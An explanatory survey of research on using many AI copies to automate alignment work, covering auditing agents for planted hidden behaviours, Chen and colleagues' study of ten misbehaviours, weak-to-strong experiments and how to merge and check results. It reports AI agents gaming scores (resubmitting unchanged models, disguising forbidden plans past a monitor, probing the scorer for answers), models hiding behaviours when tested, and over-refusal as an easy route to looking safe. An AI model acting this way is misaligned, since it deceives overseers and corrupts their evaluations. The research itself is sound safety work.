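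In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used Petri to test models for ten kinds of misbehaviour. One was compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request so that the model will comply. Chen and colleagues told the auditor to give the model an ordinary assistant role, think up a new disguise, such as a role-play or a claim of authority, and put one clearly harmful request inside it. The judge scored the worst reply in the conversation from 1 (a clear refusal) to 10 (concrete help). Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted as both auditor and judge.

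These conversations are independent tasks, because each needs only the written instructions and the judge can score each one alone. Extra copies also make rare behaviour easier to catch. If a model misbehaves in one conversation in 1,000, the chance of seeing it at least once is about 10 per cent in 100 conversations and 95 per cent in 3,000. But extra copies can't correct a mistake in the instructions or the judging, such as a judge counting polite evasion as refusal, because every conversation shares it.

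### Agents that search for planted behaviours

An audit may find nothing because the model is fine or because the audit is weak. To tell these apart, researchers plant a behaviour in a model and see whether an auditor finds it. Sam Marks and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* to test three agents they had built at Anthropic.

Marks and colleagues' investigator agent can chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. They gave it the game described in the first section, in which human teams tried to discover a model's hidden goal. A single investigator succeeded 13 per cent of the time and often fixated on an early hypothesis. When they ran many investigators in parallel and had an outer agent pool the findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent.

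This is some of the clearest evidence that parallel copies can help with an open-ended question, but the gain is smaller than it would be if the attempts were independent and someone could always recognise the right answer. Under those conditions, with a 13 per cent chance per attempt, four investigators would succeed 43 per cent of the time and ten would succeed 75 per cent of the time. Copies that start from the same state may fixate on the same wrong hypothesis, or the outer agent may sometimes pass over a correct finding. The two success rates can't distinguish between these explanations. Both rates may also be somewhat inflated, because the team had used the same game while developing the agent.

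The second agent writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher names. In 88 per cent of runs, its tests distinguished models with a planted behaviour from models without it. This work divides easily, since each copy of the agent can take a different behaviour. But the failures were concentrated in a few subtle or rare behaviours, so assigning more copies to those would probably produce more poor tests.

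The third agent isn't assigned a particular behaviour to look for. It holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel and flags whatever seems worrying. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but with so few cases, its true detection rate for such behaviours could be anywhere from about 35 to 93 per cent. Planted behaviours may also be easier or harder to find than ones that arise by accident, as Marks and colleagues acknowledge.

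Automated auditors have another advantage over people, who know the answer to an auditing game once they have played it. Researchers can restart an agent from the same state as often as they like and compare its success with and without a tool to find out whether the tool helps.

### Reading the model or only its replies

A black-box audit uses only what the model writes, while a white-box audit also uses its activations or weights, and so relies on the interpretability work in the earlier sections. In one run of the hidden-goal game, the investigator used interpretability tools to hypothesise that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it by questioning the model. Marks and colleagues found that interpretability tools and a search of the training data were crucial to winning.

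A larger test in 2026 gave a less favourable result. Anthropic released AuditBench, a set of 56 language models with planted hidden behaviours, along with an agent to audit them. The researchers trained the models not to confess when asked directly. Given 13 different sets of tools, the agent did best overall with black-box ones, especially those in which another model writes varied prompts for the model under audit. White-box tools sometimes helped, but mainly on the easier models.

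AuditBench also showed that a tool can produce accurate evidence and still not help the agent using it. Some agents used a tool too little, some couldn't separate its useful output from the noise, and others saw the right evidence but didn't form the right hypothesis from it. This is a problem for the plan to label features in bulk, because every label in a catalogue can score well without the catalogue improving the audits it was meant for.

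The agent had more success auditing models when researchers had planted the behaviour using made-up documents rather than demonstrations. Stronger training against confession made both kinds of model harder to audit. An auditor's success rate therefore depends partly on how the test models were made, and nobody knows which kind most resembles a model that has picked up a hidden aim by accident.

Black-box tools may have done well on AuditBench partly because every planted behaviour shows up in the model's replies to some prompt. They would do worse on a model that recognises a test and behaves well until it ends. To guard against this, Chen and colleagues had a judge check the conversation in some runs for signs that the model knew it was being tested, but a model that noticed and didn't mention it would pass. White-box methods have a clear advantage here. For example, researchers suppressed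 Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested and could then observe its ordinary behaviour.

But white-box audits depend more on other work. The investigators can't begin until someone has trained the dictionary and labelled its entries, and they all inherit its errors, including the gaps that feature absorption leaves.

### Ten failures, ten separate searches

Chen and colleagues had AI agents try to remove misbehaviour, not just find it. Their study, published in August 2026, tests training methods rather than interpretability, so a method succeeds if the model behaves better, even if nobody explains what changed inside it. It is still the most thorough test so far of dividing alignment work by behaviour.

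Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each of the ten behaviours, using a small open model chosen because it showed the behaviour clearly. Four other agents first surveyed the literature. Each of the five then proposed a training method, wrote it up, trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours or until progress stopped. The agents were not allowed to train the model on their own answers or those of any stronger model, or to use the test questions.

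The score came from three to five benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test cases with a scoring rule. For each benchmark $b$, the researchers measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed:

$$c_b = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

On one hallucination benchmark the untrained model scored 0.577, so a method that raised this to 0.80 would close 53 per cent of the gap to 1. The overall score is the geometric mean of these fractions, the $n$th root of their product for $n$ benchmarks. If a method closes 80, 80 and 10 per cent of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 57 per cent but the geometric mean is 40. A method that leaves any one benchmark unimproved gets an overall score of zero.

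The table gives the best result for each behaviour, as Chen and colleagues report it.

| Failure | What the benchmarks penalise | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Under pressure, contradicting what the model says otherwise | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in a document or tool output | 79% |
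| Jailbreaks | Complying with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape the text | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Harmful or covert steps to gain an unneeded advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Claims that the given source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Confident answers where the model doesn't know | 39% |
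| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The rows aren't directly comparable because the models and benchmarks differ. The ten searches ran independently, so in principle 500 agents could have worked on a hundred behaviours at once. But within each search, the five agents read one another's results on a shared leaderboard, as nine copies of Claude did in Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* in April 2026.

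The sharing may have helped. In a single sycophancy run without it, the agents closed 17.1 per cent of the gap after 150 methods, compared with 23.3 per cent with it, although scores varied by more than that between identical runs. But sharing didn't make the agents explore widely. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of proposals used the same basic technique, which trains the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. In another experiment, the researchers started the five agents on five different human ideas for resisting jailbreaks. The extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods, and by the second half of the run the mix of approaches was about as diverse as 1.3 equally popular families, out of eight known ones. Agents given different starting ideas scored no better than agents that chose their own.

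### How far the fixes carried over

The researchers held out one benchmark for each of the ten behaviours, and the top-scoring method for each behaviour beat the untrained model on it. Some of these benchmarks were similar to the ones the agents had optimised for. The held-out test for power seeking, for example, used unseen games from the same benchmark. Others differed more, such as the prompt injection test, which switched to an agent that uses tools. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

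Petri gives the most independent check, because its scenarios share no format with the benchmarks. The fixes improved almost every behaviour at every conversation length, but by very different amounts. For prompt injection, the average audit score in three-turn conversations fell from 8.7 to 2.1, where 1 is best. For deception it fell only from 7.5 to 5.7, which closed 28 per cent of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 82 per cent for the same method on the benchmarks. A team that looked only at the benchmarks would think the model far more honest than it appeared in the audit. For both behaviours, a method from the middle of the leaderboard did about as well in the audit as the winner.

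Training can also damage abilities that the researchers want to keep, so they rejected methods that clearly lowered scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. Even so, for all ten behaviours, the chosen method lowered the model's score for following instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. These drops passed the check because, with only 200 test prompts, it could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Anthropic's summary, *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, therefore overstates the result when it says the benchmarks improved "without degrading capabilities".

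### The comparison with human researchers

The researchers also asked 28 people, with an average of 2.5 years' experience in technical AI safety, to propose methods for seven of the ten behaviours. Each person had up to eight hours per idea. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get there. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person.

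The people had to submit a method without running it, though, while the agents saw a score after each attempt and could make around 150 attempts. The best of 150 noisy scores also tends to overstate how good the method is. For three of the seven behaviours, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero, as one would expect of methods that nobody could adjust. On deception, the human ideas closed 20 per cent of the gap on average and the agents' best methods closed 85 per cent, but Anthropic puts the agents' best method only 20 per cent ahead of the best human one. Those two methods used the same core idea. Chen and colleagues think the result supports a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine them.

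Of the 1,601 methods the agents proposed, the researchers flagged 39, or 2.4 per cent, for cheating. In 26 cases the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. In ten it built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. Some cases involved more than one of these. Only a lucky resubmission reached the top three on a leaderboard, and no flagged method was among the reported results.

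The true number could be higher, since the monitor was the same model as the agents and looked mainly for cheating that the agents described in their reasoning. People can miss cheating too. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes a run in which a researcher who knew the task well didn't notice that an agent was spending some of its time gaming the metric.

Chen and colleagues first published the study as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They later dropped "Reliably" and limited the title to "well-characterized" failures, in practice those that benchmarks or automated audits can already measure. The experiments and headline figures stayed the same, but they made some claims more cautious. They first described the methods as "preserving" general capability and now describe them as "largely preserving" it. They also clarified in the abstract that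 the human researchers had only one attempt.

### One cause behind several behaviours

A list of behaviours treats each item as a separate problem, but several items can have the same cause. On the benchmarks for the deception task, the small model denied a fact it knew, built on a false premise, and asserted a falsehood on request. One human proposal argued that all three come from one weakness: pressure in the prompt keeps the model from expressing an answer it would otherwise give. It cited an experiment on the same model in which copying activations from a neutral prompt into a run with a pressured one raised resistance to the pressure from 49 to 86 per cent.

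If three copies each audited one of these behaviours, they would correctly report three failures, but none would have reason to suggest a common cause. The diagnosis is still a hypothesis, but it has some support, because the agents' best method improved all three behaviours by training the model to give the same answer with and without pressure.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because tests that share a name may not measure the same thing. When a team of agents optimised a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap on that benchmark. The same method closed 2.0 per cent of the gap on a second prompt-injection benchmark and made the third worse. Three teams that each optimised one jailbreak benchmark also made almost no difference, on average, to the benchmarks they hadn't seen. A copy that reported prompt injection as fixed after one test would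 have been wrong, and running the same test again would not have revealed the error.

### Fixes that interact

The main study didn't measure whether a fix for one behaviour worsened another. Each search scored methods only on its own behaviour and the three general abilities, so a method that made a model more honest but also more biased could have scored highest. This risk is realistic because the deception method is a form of consistency training, which teaches a model to answer a manipulated prompt as it would answer the plain one. Chen and colleagues cite other research in which consistency training reinforced misaligned tendencies a model already had.

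They tested for such side effects in two longer runs on larger models with 32 and 72 billion weights. Twelve agents worked on each model for a week, and Petri scored ten behaviours together after every attempt, using 548 conversations. Small setbacks were common. On the smaller model, 135 of the 340 scored attempts made it more willing to help with something harmful. Only two attempts on that model caused a statistically clear setback on any behaviour, and none did on the larger one. Both models ended up better on all ten behaviours. This is good evidence that fixes for listed behaviours needn't conflict much when agents score the behaviours together.

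The main conflict was with helpfulness, because the easiest way to look safer on every item is to refuse more requests, including harmless ones. On the smaller model, the best attempt that passed every check scored 21.61 on the combined scale, while the highest-scoring attempt reached 48.02 but refused too often. The checks rejected 73 attempts, 69 of them for refusing too often. Ten auditors each looked for one kind of harm, and all but the one checking child safety would have preferred the rejected model that scored 48.02.

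In a similar run, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 sets of training data and closed 65 per cent of the gap across the ten behaviours combined. The released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72 per cent, though the comparison covered only the ten listed behaviours.

If fixes interact, copies can still run the tests in parallel, but they have to repeat the whole list after each change, so the rounds of fixing and testing run one after another. The number of pairs of behaviours also grows from 45 for ten behaviours to 4,950 for a hundred. Scoring the list jointly avoids testing the pairs one by one, but it only catches a behaviour that gets worse if that behaviour is on the list.

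### Behaviours that nobody listed

The two lists of behaviours that Chen and colleagues used show how much depends on who compiles them. The list for the longer runs adds self-harm, child safety and emotional reliance but omits power seeking and reward hacking. Only deception, sycophancy and concealing uncertainty appear on both. Neither list covers political bias. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures have no benchmark because they are too new, or were too minor in weaker models to seem worth testing. Agents that work by improving a score can't work on those failures.

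Suppose a thousand copies each check one listed behaviour and all report that the model is fine. The combined report is evidence only about those behaviours, in the kinds of scenarios the auditors invented, but readers could easily take it as evidence that the model is safe. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, argue that automated research could produce "catastrophically misleading safety cases" (structured arguments that a system is safe to use) even if no AI is trying to sabotage it. They think the danger is greatest where people find the work hard to judge, and it is hard to judge whether a list of behaviours is complete.

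Auditors don't have to work from a list of concerns. The agent that found seven of ten planted behaviours received no description of them. Anthropic also used it on Claude Opus 4 before release, and it found that the model tended to drift into spiritual and mystical language in long conversations, which the company called a "spiritual bliss" state. Few people would have thought to list that in advance. Once a search finds a new behaviour, the agent that writes tests can add it to the list, and other copies can then measure it in parallel.

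Open-ended search still has blind spots. An auditor can report only what it notices and thinks strange, so thousands of auditors could miss a behaviour that looks normal in each conversation, such as a slight preference for one company's products. It is hard to know when to stop searching, because finding nothing new may mean only that the copies keep trying similar things. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the failures of the next generation of AI systems from the records of earlier ones, but this would work best for failures that resemble past ones.

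Searching without a list also produces far more material for people to check. To find those seven behaviours, the agent searched broadly and collected many possibly worrying transcripts, which Marks and colleagues say a person must then review. If one run flags 200 conversations and a person needs three minutes for each, the review takes ten hours. A hundred runs in parallel would finish about as quickly as one, but reviewing their results would take 1,000 hours.

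## Combining and checking the work of many copies

A label takes less time to review than an audit transcript, but a labelling job produces far more items to review. If copies label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL and get 95 per cent right, the catalogue will contain about 15,000 wrong labels, and nothing in it will distinguish them from the correct ones.

### Errors in bulk

Someone who looks up one neuron has a 95 per cent chance of finding a correct label. Someone who builds an explanation out of many labels is worse off. If an account of a circuit rests on 20 labels, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is

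$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

With 50 labels, the chance that an account has no errors falls to about 8 per cent. For a 20-label account to be 95 per cent likely to have no errors, the copies could get only about one label in 400 wrong. The errors probably aren't independent, because some kinds of neuron are harder to label than others. If the errors cluster, more accounts will have none, but an account of a difficult part of the network is likely to contain several.

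A team could assign other copies to check the labels. If these copies rejected 90 per cent of the wrong labels and 5 per cent of the right ones, they would reject about 13,800 wrong labels and 14,600 right ones, and miss about 1,500 wrong ones. A person who spent three minutes on each rejected label would need about 1,400 hours to review them all.

Estimating the error rate takes much less time. Checking a random sample of 400 labels takes 20 hours and would put the rate at about 5 per cent, give or take two points. Readers would then know how far to trust the catalogue, but not where the errors are. Researchers can also test an assembled account on the network, as Wang and colleagues did with the circuit for Mary and John. If the test fails, they know the account is wrong but not which of its 20 labels caused the failure, and they cannot run the test until the account has been assembled.

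### Why agreement between copies is weak evidence

One way to reduce errors is to have several copies interpret each neuron and keep the most common answer. If each copy is right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of 11 copies is right about 99 per cent of the time. But the copies have the same weights, so if one misinterprets a neuron, the others will probably make the same mistake.

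Survey researchers have a similar problem when they interview several people from one household, who tend to give similar answers. They correct for it by calculating how many independent interviews the sample is worth. If $n$ judgements are equally variable and every pair has correlation $r$, their average is as precise as the average of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

independent judgements. With 1,000 copies and a correlation of 0.3, the bottom line is 1 + 999 × 0.3 = 300.7, so the copies count as about 3.3 independent opinions.

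| Correlation | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies | Ceiling ($1/r$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Measured correlations in whether copies' answers are right tend to be above 0.3. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning*, sampled up to 32 answers per question from small open models and found correlations of 0.45 to 0.79. On school maths problems, 32 answers were equivalent to only 1.7 to 2.1 independent ones. One model got 79 per cent right with a single answer and 82 per cent by majority vote, although the formula for independent votes predicted almost 100. Wording the prompt in eight different ways lowered the correlation by 16 per cent on average, but it changed the accuracy of the vote only a little and sometimes lowered it.

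Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, found a correlation of 0.4 to 0.6 between a model's answers to the same question in the logs they analysed. At that level, sampling 10,000 answers to each question measures a model's average score about as precisely as two independent answers would. Most of the correlation arises because some questions are hard for a model and others easy. It doesn't mean that copies influence one another on a single question. The model's success rate on the same question hardly changed between separate runs.

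Asking more copies the same question shows more reliably which answer the model gives most often. If that answer is wrong, a larger vote is more likely to return it. In one data set, a small model answered each of 500 competition maths problems 256 times. The right answer appeared at least once for 88 per cent of the problems but was the most common answer for only 45 per cent, and the vote's accuracy stopped improving after about 64 answers. Similarly, if 700 of 1,000 copies label a neuron "ships", the team learns that this model tends to give such neurons that label, which could still be wrong.

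Copies can also agree because they are all right. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies the same formula to repeated yes-or-no judgements by one model. It calculates the correlation separately for items whose correct answer is yes and those whose correct answer is no. Without this step, an accurate model's judgements look highly correlated just because they are correct. But the calculation requires a set of items with known answers, which a new catalogue of neurons doesn't have.

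Using different models helps less than one might hope, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues also had some models grade others. The graders marked wrong answers as right when they had made the same mistake, which inflated the scores of weaker models, especially those from the grader's own company.

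*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found an even stronger pattern, in which models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5, though for 98.4 per cent of the questions at least one model was right.

All these tests used exam-style questions. Multiple choice limits wrong answers to a few options, so wrong labels written in free text might agree less often. But copies of one labeller usually read the same passages when labelling a neuron, which would make their errors more alike.

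A program can check a proposed label for a neuron by comparing it with recorded activations. Suppose each copy independently has a 5 per cent chance of finding the right explanation of an obscure neuron. Among 100 copies, the chance that at least one finds it is over 99 per cent. A good test would identify that explanation, whereas a majority vote would discard it. Adding copies therefore helps far more when such a test is available.

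### Nine copies on one problem

In an April 2026 experiment, Anthropic gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 an open research problem with a test of this kind. The problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, is to train a strong model using only answers from a weaker one, which makes many mistakes. It stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. In the main version, the models had to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer.

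The copies tried to raise a score called the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{a - a_{\text{weak}}}{a_{\text{ceiling}} - a_{\text{weak}}}$$

Here $a$ is the strong model's accuracy after training with the method, $a_{\text{weak}}$ is the weak teacher's accuracy, and $a_{\text{ceiling}}$ is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct answers. If the teacher's accuracy is 60 per cent and the ceiling is 80 per cent, a method that reaches 75 per cent scores 0.75.

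*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes a system in which each copy had its own workspace. The copies could post findings to a shared forum, store code for the others to use, and send predictions to a server that returned a score. At first they followed a fixed workflow of proposing an idea, planning, coding and testing. They did better without it, because they could test a doubtful assumption with a small experiment before starting a full training run.

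Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods, reaching a best score of 0.23. The copies reached 0.97 in five days, with 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. The comparison favours the copies somewhat, because they could invent new methods while the people tuned existing ones. The copies could also submit as often as they liked, which Wen and colleagues acknowledge made the test set part of the tuning process.

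Some copies exploited the scoring. Some changed a single prediction and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer for that example. Others tried many random seeds and kept the one that happened to score best. Others ran a piece of code to see whether it worked, though they were supposed to predict this from the weak teacher's answers. Anthropic disqualified the cheating entries it found. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and limiting submissions stopped them only when the limit was about ten in hundreds of hours.

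The researchers gave each copy a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. When they ran nine copies without these starting points, the copies soon settled on a few similar ideas, especially training the strong model on its own predictions. These copies made much less progress but still scored almost three times the human baseline. But in the later study of ten misbehaviours, starting the agents on different human proposals didn't help.

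Wen and colleagues also had Claude write a large pool of specific research ideas before the work began. The copies did much worse with this list. Most of the ideas were of a few kinds, and many that sounded principled failed when a copy tried them. This is evidence against the premise that someone can list the units of work in advance, at least for an open research question.

The findings transferred only partly. The best method scored 0.94 on a maths task and 0.47 on a coding task, still about twice the human baseline. The next best scored 0.75 on maths but made the strong model worse than its teacher on code. In a trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, one of the methods improved results by half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic describes it in its summary as the most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78.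 They suspect they applied it badly, having tried only one simple way of getting the model's judgements.

Wen and colleagues write that thousands of copies could in principle compress months of human research into hours. Their experiment doesn't test this, because both teams had nine copies and nobody measured how long one copy would take. Dividing 800 hours among 1,000 copies would give each copy 48 minutes. A single training run in the experiment could take almost two hours, so many copies wouldn't finish one experiment, let alone learn from another copy's. More copies could try more ideas in each round, but the number of rounds sets a minimum time.

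### Progress that a program can measure

Weak-to-strong supervision already had a score. *Prospects for Alignment Automation* argues that researchers can construct one for interpretability too, and that this makes the field easier to automate than most alignment work. According to the paper, a useful interpretability method should help someone answer questions about a model's behaviour with fewer resources than testing the model would take. Researchers can write such questions today, without any progress in interpretability, and AI agents can then improve their methods against them, much as they improve a program against a benchmark.

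The questions must take a lot of computation to answer by brute force but be easy to check. For example, which of a set of possible training examples would improve the model most? A researcher can find out by training on each in turn, and the result becomes the answer key. A research agent develops a method using some of the questions. The method then analyses the model once, without access to the remaining questions, and saves its analysis. A separate agent answers the remaining questions both with and without this analysis, and the method is scored on how much the analysis improves the answers and reduces the computation needed. According to the essay, about 25 kinds of question would probably be enough.

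This design largely avoids the merge step. A thousand copies could each submit a method, and a program would keep the best one. But with so many submissions, the winner may just be lucky. If a useless method had an even chance of seeming to help on each of 25 questions, it would seem to help on at least 20 of them about once in 500 tries. Among 1,000 useless methods, about two would do that well. Researchers would have to test the winner again on questions that had not been used to test any submission.

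The essay estimates that developing a new paradigm in interpretability requires AI systems that can manage 40 to 1,000 hours of connected work. It assumes that the length of task AI systems can complete doubles every 100 to 250 days, and so predicts automation between 2027 and 2030, with 66 per cent confidence. Going from 40 hours to 1,000 takes between four and five doublings, which is one to three years at those rates, so uncertainty about the difficulty of the research explains much of the range of dates.

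The essay's full list of odds for what optimising such a score would produce includes a case in which interpretability loses:

| Outcome | Odds |
|---|---|
| A full decompilation of the network into concepts people understand | 5% |
| A general decomposition that recovers much of the network's performance | 35% |
| A collection of task-specific devices with no common account | 25% |
| Methods that use only inputs and outputs beat interpretability on every score | 15% |
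| Something else | 20% |

On these odds, there is a 40 per cent chance of getting a general account of the network and a 40 per cent chance that the best methods score well without providing such an account.

The essay's score also can't include questions that depend on a language model's judgement, because the agents would learn the judge's biases instead of explaining the network. This rules out directly rewarding a method for finding situations in which a model schemes (covertly and strategically pursues a hidden aim), since someone has to judge whether its behaviour counts as scheming. According to the essay, a good decomposition should help distinguish a model that deliberately underperforms from one that merely fails, but it probably wouldn't reveal a long-term plan if the texts used to develop it were much shorter than the plan.

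### Work that is hard to judge

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, discusses what such a score leaves out. It distinguishes crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on whether an answer is correct, from fuzzy ones. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture shows a bus. The paper is concerned about those where people's judgement is systematically wrong. Two of these are essential to safety: deciding how much an experiment on a test model reveals about a real one, and deciding how much evidence many related results provide together.

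The paper gives an example of ten research papers that each provide evidence that a new model isn't scheming. For illustration, suppose the probability of scheming starts at one in two, and each paper would always reach a favourable result about an honest model and would do so half the time about a scheming one. If the papers are independent, ten favourable results lower the probability of scheming to about one in 1,000. But if there is a 10 per cent chance that they all rest on the same false assumption, and would then all come out favourable whatever the model was like, the probability falls only to about one in eleven. Even if every paper followed its method correctly, treating the ten results as independent evidence would then understate the probability of scheming.

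Copies that analyse the same model with the same sparse autoencoder are in the same position. If the dictionary has no entry for some kind of deception, a thousand reports that found no deception all have the same gap. The paper adds that such dependencies can be hard to find, because a group of results can depend on one another even when every pair of them is independent.

It also argues that automated research makes errors harder to catch than human research does. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents also make unfamiliar mistakes. For instance, an agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model under test what the researchers were looking for. Elsewhere in science, later work corrects many such errors, but an error about whether a powerful model is safe might be discovered only after someone has deployed it.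 *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* describes the same difficulty as a lack of tasks with safe and direct feedback. Interpretability has more such feedback than most alignment work, because ablating a component of a finished model endangers nobody. But such feedback is scarce when researchers use the findings to predict how a more capable model will behave.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more optimistic. He sorts research by how people evaluate it. They judge some work mainly by whether a number went up. They judge what he calls normal science by whether a hypothesis fits the data and makes new predictions that come true, and they have a good record of doing this. They judge conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, mostly by thinking about it, and their record there is much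 weaker. He considers a good deal of alignment work to be normal science. By this division, scoring a label belongs to the first group, testing a proposed circuit by ablation is normal science, and deciding whether a set of circuits shows that a model is safe is at least partly conceptual.

Carlsmith separates judging a piece of research from judging the process that produced it. If people can't tell whether an AI's conceptual work is good, they can study how it behaves on work they can check, and try to establish whether its quality carries over. He suggests using large numbers of AI researchers on checkable work to test these methods of evaluation. The Security Institute's researchers think this leaves a gap, because measuring how well quality carries over to a task requires some way of judging that task. They propose practising on problems that experts can judge but other people can't,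 and on finished research projects that are too recent for the AI to have seen. Neither proposal would settle a question that no expert can judge, but both would show whether a method of evaluation fails on easier questions.

### Ways to merge results

Results can be combined by a model, a coordinator or people, or in a shared record. Matching the labels to the right numbers is trivial. The table compares ways to turn the labels into an account.

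| Way of merging | What it loses | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising model | Rare details, and links between results in different batches | How much a model can read at once |
| Shared record | Findings that nobody looks for | Reading time, which grows with the square of the number of copies |
| Coordinating agent | Anything the reports omit, and hypotheses it gives up too soon | One agent reading reports in turn |
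| Human review | Whatever falls outside the sample people read | People's working hours |

The quickest way to combine the copies' work is to have a model summarise it. If the model condenses 100 labels at a time, it can reduce the 307,200 neuron labels for GPT-2 XL to 3,072 paragraphs, then 31, then one. If an important detail has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each of these three rounds, it has a 73 per cent chance of reaching the final summary. Two details that matter only in combination are more likely to be lost, because neither looks important in its own batch. Haklay and colleagues' system ran the same risk when it grouped circuit components from written descriptions alone.

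*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* suggests a way to measure such losses. An agent would periodically write a few new papers to replace a large body of research, and its score would be how well another agent could predict the original conclusions from the new papers alone. People would have less to read and fewer overlapping results to weigh. But the score rewards faithful summaries, so an error repeated throughout the original research would carry over into the new papers.

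A shared record keeps everything, but each copy has to find what is relevant. Wen and colleagues compared three ways of giving their nine copies access to earlier findings. Searching a remote database by keyword worked poorly, and so did a more flexible remote search, because the copies still typed in what amounted to keywords. The copies did best when each had all the findings in its own workspace and could browse them, since they came across things they wouldn't have thought to search for.

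Each copy has more to browse as the group grows. If every copy posts 500 tokens an hour, each copy in a group of nine has 4,000 tokens of other copies' findings to read for every hour of work. In a group of 1,000, each copy has about 500,000 tokens to read, or about half a billion across the group. The copies would have to read selectively, which brings back the problem of knowing what to search for.

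A shared record can also make copies less independent. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes runs at the research organisation Arcadia Impact in which four to six Claude agents could read one another's work and see a leaderboard. One agent abandoned its own experiment to copy a competitor's. In another run, agents had to gather evidence for an essay about Claude's influence on AI safety researchers, and a language model scored the drafts. After about 150 submissions the essay had barely changed, because the agents had realised that the scores were noisy and kept resubmitting the same text, hoping for a higher score.

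The agents converged even without sharing. When the researchers repeated the essay task with a different Claude model, the new group chose the same main evidence, Claude's share of the changes to a piece of testing software, though nobody had suggested it. In the most successful run, the score reached its maximum almost at once, so the agents devised harder tests of their own and found a better method.

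A coordinating agent can prevent some of this by assigning different work to each copy and comparing their reports. Pooling investigators' findings through an outer agent helped in Marks and colleagues' hidden-goal game. But the coordinator reads reports serially, which limits the speedup from adding copies under Amdahl's law. At half a minute per report, reading 1,000 reports takes more than eight hours, while a copy needs only two minutes to label a neuron. Thirty-two assistants who each read about 32 reports could cut the reading time to roughly half an hour, but the coordinator would then see a connection between two reports only if both assistants mentioned the relevant facts.

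Coordinators can also do harm by giving too much direction, as the fixed workflow did in Wen and colleagues' early trials. In a separate study that Anthropic lists among its alignment research, teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents. This matters for safety work because each agent may behave acceptably by its own standards while nobody takes responsibility for the result.

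Human review is the only one of these methods that doesn't rely on another model's judgement, but it is the first to run out of capacity. One of Arcadia Impact's runs lasts about 16 hours and produces around 200 submissions. At 15 minutes each, a person would need 50 hours to read them. The submissions also get harder to read as a run goes on, because the agents increasingly describe their work in private shorthand. Researchers also tend to ask an AI to search the logs for what they already expect to find.

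Better records can make the reading faster. In their study of ten misbehaviours, Chen and colleagues required each agent to write a short paper on its method before training the model. The system froze the text before any results came in, so the agent could not invent a justification afterwards. An AI monitor then rejected the method if the code differed materially from the paper or if the paper omitted something needed to repeat the work. A commenter on the Arcadia Impact post proposed a stricter test, in which agents submit only instructions and are scored on the method a separate agent builds from them. Instructions too vague for the second agent to follow would score badly, but those it can follow may still be hard for a person to understand.
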